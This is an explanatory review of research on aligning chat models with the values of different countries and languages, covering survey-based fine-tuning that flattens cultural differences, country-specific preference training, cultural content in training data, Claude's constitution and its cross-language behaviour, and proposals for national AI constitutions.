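Finished chat models often give answers that poorly match the views of a language's speakers. One remedy is to train the models on what people in different countries say they believe. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six small chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, using answers to the World Values Survey (WVS). The models' answers moved closer to those of the people they had to imitate, but also became nearly the same for every country.

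### Closer to respondents, less distinct between countries

The models answered 31 survey questions in English, each time playing one of 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries. The prompt gave the person's country, age, sex, region, class, education and marital status. For questions with ordered options, Zhang and colleagues score the similarity of two answers like this:

$$S(a,b)=1-\frac{|a-b|}{n-1}$$

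Here $a$ and $b$ are the positions of the answers on the scale and $n$ is the number of options. With four options, neighbouring answers have a similarity of 0.67. If a question's options have no order, identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0.

Alignment is the average similarity $S$ between the model's answer for a person and that person's own answer. Diversity is the average of $1-S$ between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are percentages. A model that answers identically for everyone has a diversity of 0, and the real respondents' answers have a diversity of 37.9.

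The researchers fine-tuned the models on answers from 20 people per country, about 24,000 examples in all. They also trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian examples, to see how much these two countries influenced the result. The table shows the diversity scores.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All 14 countries | Without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
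| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity fell even further in four of the six models when the United States and Australia were left out of the training data. American and Australian answers therefore can't be the main cause of the flattening, although the data still included English-speaking Western opinion from New Zealand. Training without the two countries also lowered alignment with the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst. It fell in all six models, by 3% to 24% of its original value, whereas training on all 14 countries had raised it in three.

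Before fine-tuning, the models used an average of 2.1 to 2.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people. After fine-tuning, they used 1.1 to 1.7. On a question about how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every person, although 54% of the respondents had chosen "trust somewhat".

The way alignment is scored encourages models to give everyone the same answer. On the trust question, 27% of people chose "do not trust very much", 15% chose the most distrustful option, and about 4% chose the most trustful one. These shares imply that a model that always answered "trust somewhat" would score 79. One that reproduced the human shares exactly, but couldn't tell which person held which view, would score only 73. Even the uniform answer the models settled on would score 74. A model therefore scores higher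 by repeating one of these answers than by reproducing the disagreement, unless a person's age, class and country predict their answer well.

The same shares show a weakness in the diversity measure. Two countries with exactly this spread of opinion would score 27 for diversity between their respondents, even though the countries didn't differ. The human score of 37.9 therefore includes a lot of disagreement within each country, and the fall in the models' scores exaggerates how much cultural difference they lost. But a score near zero still means almost no difference, either between countries or within them. The models' scores also use only the most probable answer, so they miss any change in a model's leaning that didn't alter its first choice.

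Zhang and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the model. In most of their tests, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active on these questions before training were still among the most active afterward. They don't present this as proof, and a simpler cause, the pressure to give a safe answer, may be enough to explain the result.

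### From survey answers to judgments in ten languages

A model can learn to fill in a questionnaire without applying the values anywhere else. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *From Surveys to Narratives*. For each of ten linguistic and cultural settings, such as Korean, Turkish and the Spanish of Argentina and Mexico, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on that culture's World Values Survey answers. They then had the models judge whether texts were offensive, using more than 68,000 texts from these settings. Unlike most work of this kind, the study includes both the base and chat versions of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B.

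| Llama 3.1 8B | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable answers before | Unusable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Chat model | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2% | 10.8% |

Survey training raised the base model's score and slightly lowered the chat model's. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that it mostly taught the models to answer in the required form and gave them little understanding of cultural values. This explanation fits the base model's result. But the chat model's score fell even though its share of unusable answers halved, so its usable judgments must have become worse. More than half of the chat model's loss came from Spanish, where its F1 dropped from 39.1 to 25.9.

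If an adapter had learned something specific to Korea, it should do better on Korean texts than the Turkish or German adapter does. The researchers measure this with a distinctiveness score:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

$M_{j,i}$ is the F1 of the adapter for culture $j$ on texts from culture $i$, and $n$ is the number of cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter for those texts scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75. A total of 1 means that no adapter scores higher on a culture's texts than that culture's own adapter.

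They then added narrative text to the survey data, using Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of social norms illustrated by everyday situations. The table gives the distinctiveness scores for three chat models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
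| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The paper's abstract reports a consistent improvement from the narratives, but only NormAd raised the score in all three models. Wikipedia made almost no difference, and combining all three sources was never better than using the survey alone. NormAd may have helped more because its concrete situations are closer to the task of judging what offends people.

The score also has a serious flaw as a test of flattening: if all ten adapters behaved identically, each would tie for the best result on its own culture, and $D$ would be exactly 1. Qwen's high scores could therefore mean that its adapters are well specialized or that they barely differ. Llama's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 is better evidence, because a score of 0.76 means that adapters for other cultures often did clearly better than a culture's own adapter, and NormAd reduced that mismatch.

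### One model for each country

Preference optimization needs pairs of answers, which survey data doesn't contain. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn each person's answers to a combined edition of the WVS and the European Values Study into everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma comes with one reply that fits the person's values and one that contradicts them. The released dataset has about 500,000 such pairs from 2,000 people in 20 countries, all in English. The researchers kept only questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about personal habits or how the world is.

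They used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model for each of five countries. They tested the models with a different cultural framework, GLOBE, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorizing the survey. GLOBE is a study of more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies that rates cultures on nine dimensions, including assertiveness and planning for the future. The models responded to 900 dilemmas, GPT-5 Mini rated each response on GLOBE's 1-to-7 scale, and the researchers compared the average ratings with the country's actual ones.

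Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user lived reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. In a blind comparison, people in India, Brazil and Japan picked the trained model's reply as more typical of their country 66% of the time, though the 58% in Brazil could be due to chance. The researchers chose the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

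The five country models nonetheless ended up close together. The real profiles of two of these countries are on average 0.494 points apart on GLOBE's scale, while the trained models' profiles were 0.089 apart, only 18% of the real difference. The training data can't be the main reason for this similarity, because a simple classifier given a person's pairs could identify the person's country, out of the five, 78% of the time.

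These figures also limit how much of the improvement was specific to a country. For India, training cut the error from 1.304 to 0.943. If the India model is about as close to the other four as the average suggests, a model trained for Japan or Zimbabwe would have an error of at most about 1.03 against India's profile, which is already about 21% below the error before training. In that case, training on any of the five countries could produce most of the apparent move towards India.

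SFT on the preferred replies alone kept more of the difference, 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the training method causes much of the loss. The result is also a reason for caution about the theoretical expectation that SFT makes answers more similar across languages while preference optimization preserves their differences. However, that expectation concerned training on one set of data for every language, whereas here each country had its own data and its own copy of the model.

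### Answers that raters never get to choose

In ordinary preference data, most pairs contain two answers with nearly the same stance, so training on them changes a model's values little. Recruiting raters from more countries doesn't solve this. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a loved one has died. One rater would prefer a reply that draws on faith, and another a secular one. If both replies are secular, the raters can only choose between styles, and the first rater's preference for a religious reply never enters the data.

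*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared the values people prefer in replies with the values that chat models express. In the study, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among replies written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. Only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range of values that 21 chat models expressed when answering freely in English. When a model wrote four separate answers to one prompt, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time.

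To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. At least one answer was then traditional 60% of the time. To test whether this variety mattered for training, they took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick whichever answer better fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers expressed the chosen value hardly more than before, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the varied answers beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o replaced the human raters and also judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers, but not yet what it would learn from real people's choices.

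The researchers then collected real choices in the same way. Their dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Of these, 66% are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in HH-RLHF. But Brazil is the only Portuguese-speaking country included, so a model trained on the dataset would learn nothing about opinion in Portugal.

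Varied answers alone may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues trained models on the Indian and Brazilian parts of Community Alignment. On their test, the Indian data brought the model somewhat closer to India's profile, but the Brazilian data didn't help with Brazil's. Both parts contained more pairs than the corresponding parts of PLURAL. The comparison favours PLURAL, which was designed to isolate values, while Community Alignment's raters also cared about other qualities.

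The prompts are another bottleneck. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label whether each of 5.6 million training examples contained anything specific to a culture, such as a festival, custom or local dispute.

| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci | SFT | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimization | 17.9% |
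| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | SFT, written by volunteers worldwide | 68.0% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a decline at every stage, though in their figures UltraFeedback has a larger share than Dolci. They labelled whole documents for pretraining but only the prompts for later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. They also sampled equally from every language in CulturaX except English, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in real training. These differences are too small to explain the contrast with reasoning data. Aya's high share shows that post-training data can have more cultural content if the people who write it come from many places.

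### Two assistants from one Mistral model

Models adapted for a particular market show what post-training can do to one language without changing pretraining. Sarvam-M, which an Indian company adapted for users in India, and Mistral's Magistral both derive from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked both models 20 general questions in six languages about topics such as health, business and education. Another model, Command A, scored the quality of the replies.

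Sarvam-M did best in English and Hindi, and Magistral in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Since the two models share their pretraining, the difference must come from what their developers did afterwards. But Jain and Chopra didn't test Mistral Small 3.1 itself, so the comparison can't show whether Sarvam-M gained in Hindi, Magistral lost, or both. They also didn't score values, and a model can give fuller advice in Hindi without changing how it describes a good marriage.

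To measure culture more directly, the researchers also translated all the replies into English and asked a language model which culture each one reflected. The model linked most replies to a culture associated with the original language, even though the questions mentioned no country. Researchers could connect this result to the problem of language gaps by giving both Mistral descendants and their common ancestor a set of moral questions in Hindi and English. Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland with public base and chat versions, would suit the same test.

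### Written constitutions

Some developers write down the values they want a model to express. Anthropic trains its Claude models with constitutional AI, in which a model first revises its answers to fit a list of principles and learns from the revisions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses a model's judgments based on those principles instead of human ratings. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the 2023 constitution drew on sources including the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) lists principles from that version. Under two of them, the model should choose the answer least likely to offend people from non-Western traditions or from poorer, less industrialized countries.

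These principles don't seem to have made Claude's stated values less Western. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, 55 WVS questions on which countries disagree strongly. Its answers correlated most closely with those of Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85), while the United States came 14th (0.77). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of 90 countries' averages. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a country can average 10 out of 10 only if every respondent chooses 10, while a single model can easily do so.

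Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay, and added a sentence saying which of twelve countries the user was writing from. In three-quarters of cases, the position behind Claude's advice stayed the same. When it changed, it moved towards the named country's values 60% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 rated its own advice, but a person who checked 40 of the ratings agreed closely with them.

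Pretraining and human feedback, rather than the constitution, could have produced this profile. Chat models from other developers also rate homosexuality at the permissive end of the scale. Separating these influences would require a version of Claude trained without the constitution.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a 79-page document explaining the model's intended character. The document doesn't settle how Claude should behave across languages. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses about 310,000 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic did not choose these differences, doesn't know which training data caused them, and is unsure how much variation is desirable.

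This is compatible with Claude's steadiness in the advice test. Warmth and rigour describe how a model treats the user, and a model could give the same opinion gently in Hindi and bluntly in Russian. But manner can affect what the user concludes. In Anthropic's example, two people with the same business plan may form different impressions of its quality because one asked in Hindi and the other in Russian.

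### Should the language of a question change the answer?

The case for keeping cultural differences is that no answer is culturally neutral. A model that gives the Dutch or German view of family duty favors that view, even if it applies it equally to everyone. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living constitutions* that a country which builds its own model without deciding on its values will end up with those of the large AI companies. They also argue that disagreement over what is harmful or respectful gives developers real information about a society, and that settling it by picking one answer hides whose view was chosen.

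There is also a practical argument. Someone in Bangladesh who asks whether to defy their parents over a marriage may face different laws, family pressures and consequences from someone in Sweden. Advice that ignores these differences can be bad even by Swedish values. But the differences depend on where the person lives rather than the language they speak, so a Bengali speaker in Stockholm needs to know about Swedish law.

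Opponents of variation can argue that it treats users unfairly. Jain and Chopra hold that people should get answers of the same quality whatever language they use. Few would dispute this for medical facts. It is harder to apply to moral advice, where people disagree about what makes an answer good. Still, a bilingual user who gets opposite answers to the same dilemma in two languages has reason to distrust both.

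Stereotyping is a more serious objection, because a person's language reveals little about their values. A model that relied on language would treat English speakers in the United Kingdom and Nigeria alike, although the two countries differ widely on divorce. Even a language spoken in a single country has speakers who reject the majority view. Agarwal and colleagues asked their evaluators separately which reply was typical of their country and which matched their own values. One Japanese evaluator said that Japanese society prizes harmony but that they cared more about individual expression. A model that had learned "Japanese values" perfectly would have served this person worse than the original model. *Aligned but Flattened* suggests that the danger is real, since fine-tuning pushed its models towards a single answer for almost everyone.

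Many people think some rights should not depend on language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* asked eleven chat models about governments that restrict rights such as free expression or education, and scored their support for the restriction from 1 to 5. Most models were clearly more supportive in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 scored 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The study includes no survey of Hindi or Chinese speakers, so it provides no evidence that these answers represent their views. People who want models to keep cultural differences have no reason to want this variation, which may come from machine translation or weaker training in those languages.

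The real conflict arises where a local majority rejects a right. PLURAL's country models barely changed on gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that existing safety training limited the change. Their dataset includes arguments that men have a stronger claim to jobs, wherever a respondent expressed that view. They ask whether a model that learned to repeat those arguments would be representing a culture or reproducing a harmful bias, and leave the answer to others. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, want Anthropic to anchor the ethical terms in Claude's constitution in international human rights law, which would settle many such cases in favour of equality. Pourdavood replies in effect that someone still has to select, interpret and weigh the rights, and that the people who did so for Claude worked within one cultural tradition.

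Beltoft and colleagues propose a national constitution for an AI model that would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Commitments grounded in human rights would count as settled from the start. Opponents of a provision would have to show three things to have it marked as contested: that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, that a social group shares it and not just individuals, and that it concerns values instead of facts. The constitution would then print the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing.

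In a simulation, the process stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the deciding body acted in good faith. The simulation tests whether hostile participants can take control of the document. Beltoft and colleagues assume that a model trained on the document would follow it, but the simulation can't test that assumption.

For contested provisions, the model could set out the range of views, use the majority's wording by default, or pass the question to a human. The first option would give Danish and Arabic speakers the same answer and tell both that people disagree. The proposal is easiest to apply in Denmark, its main example, because language and country nearly coincide there. A model that serves Spanish or Arabic speakers would need something other than the prompt language to determine whose constitution applies.
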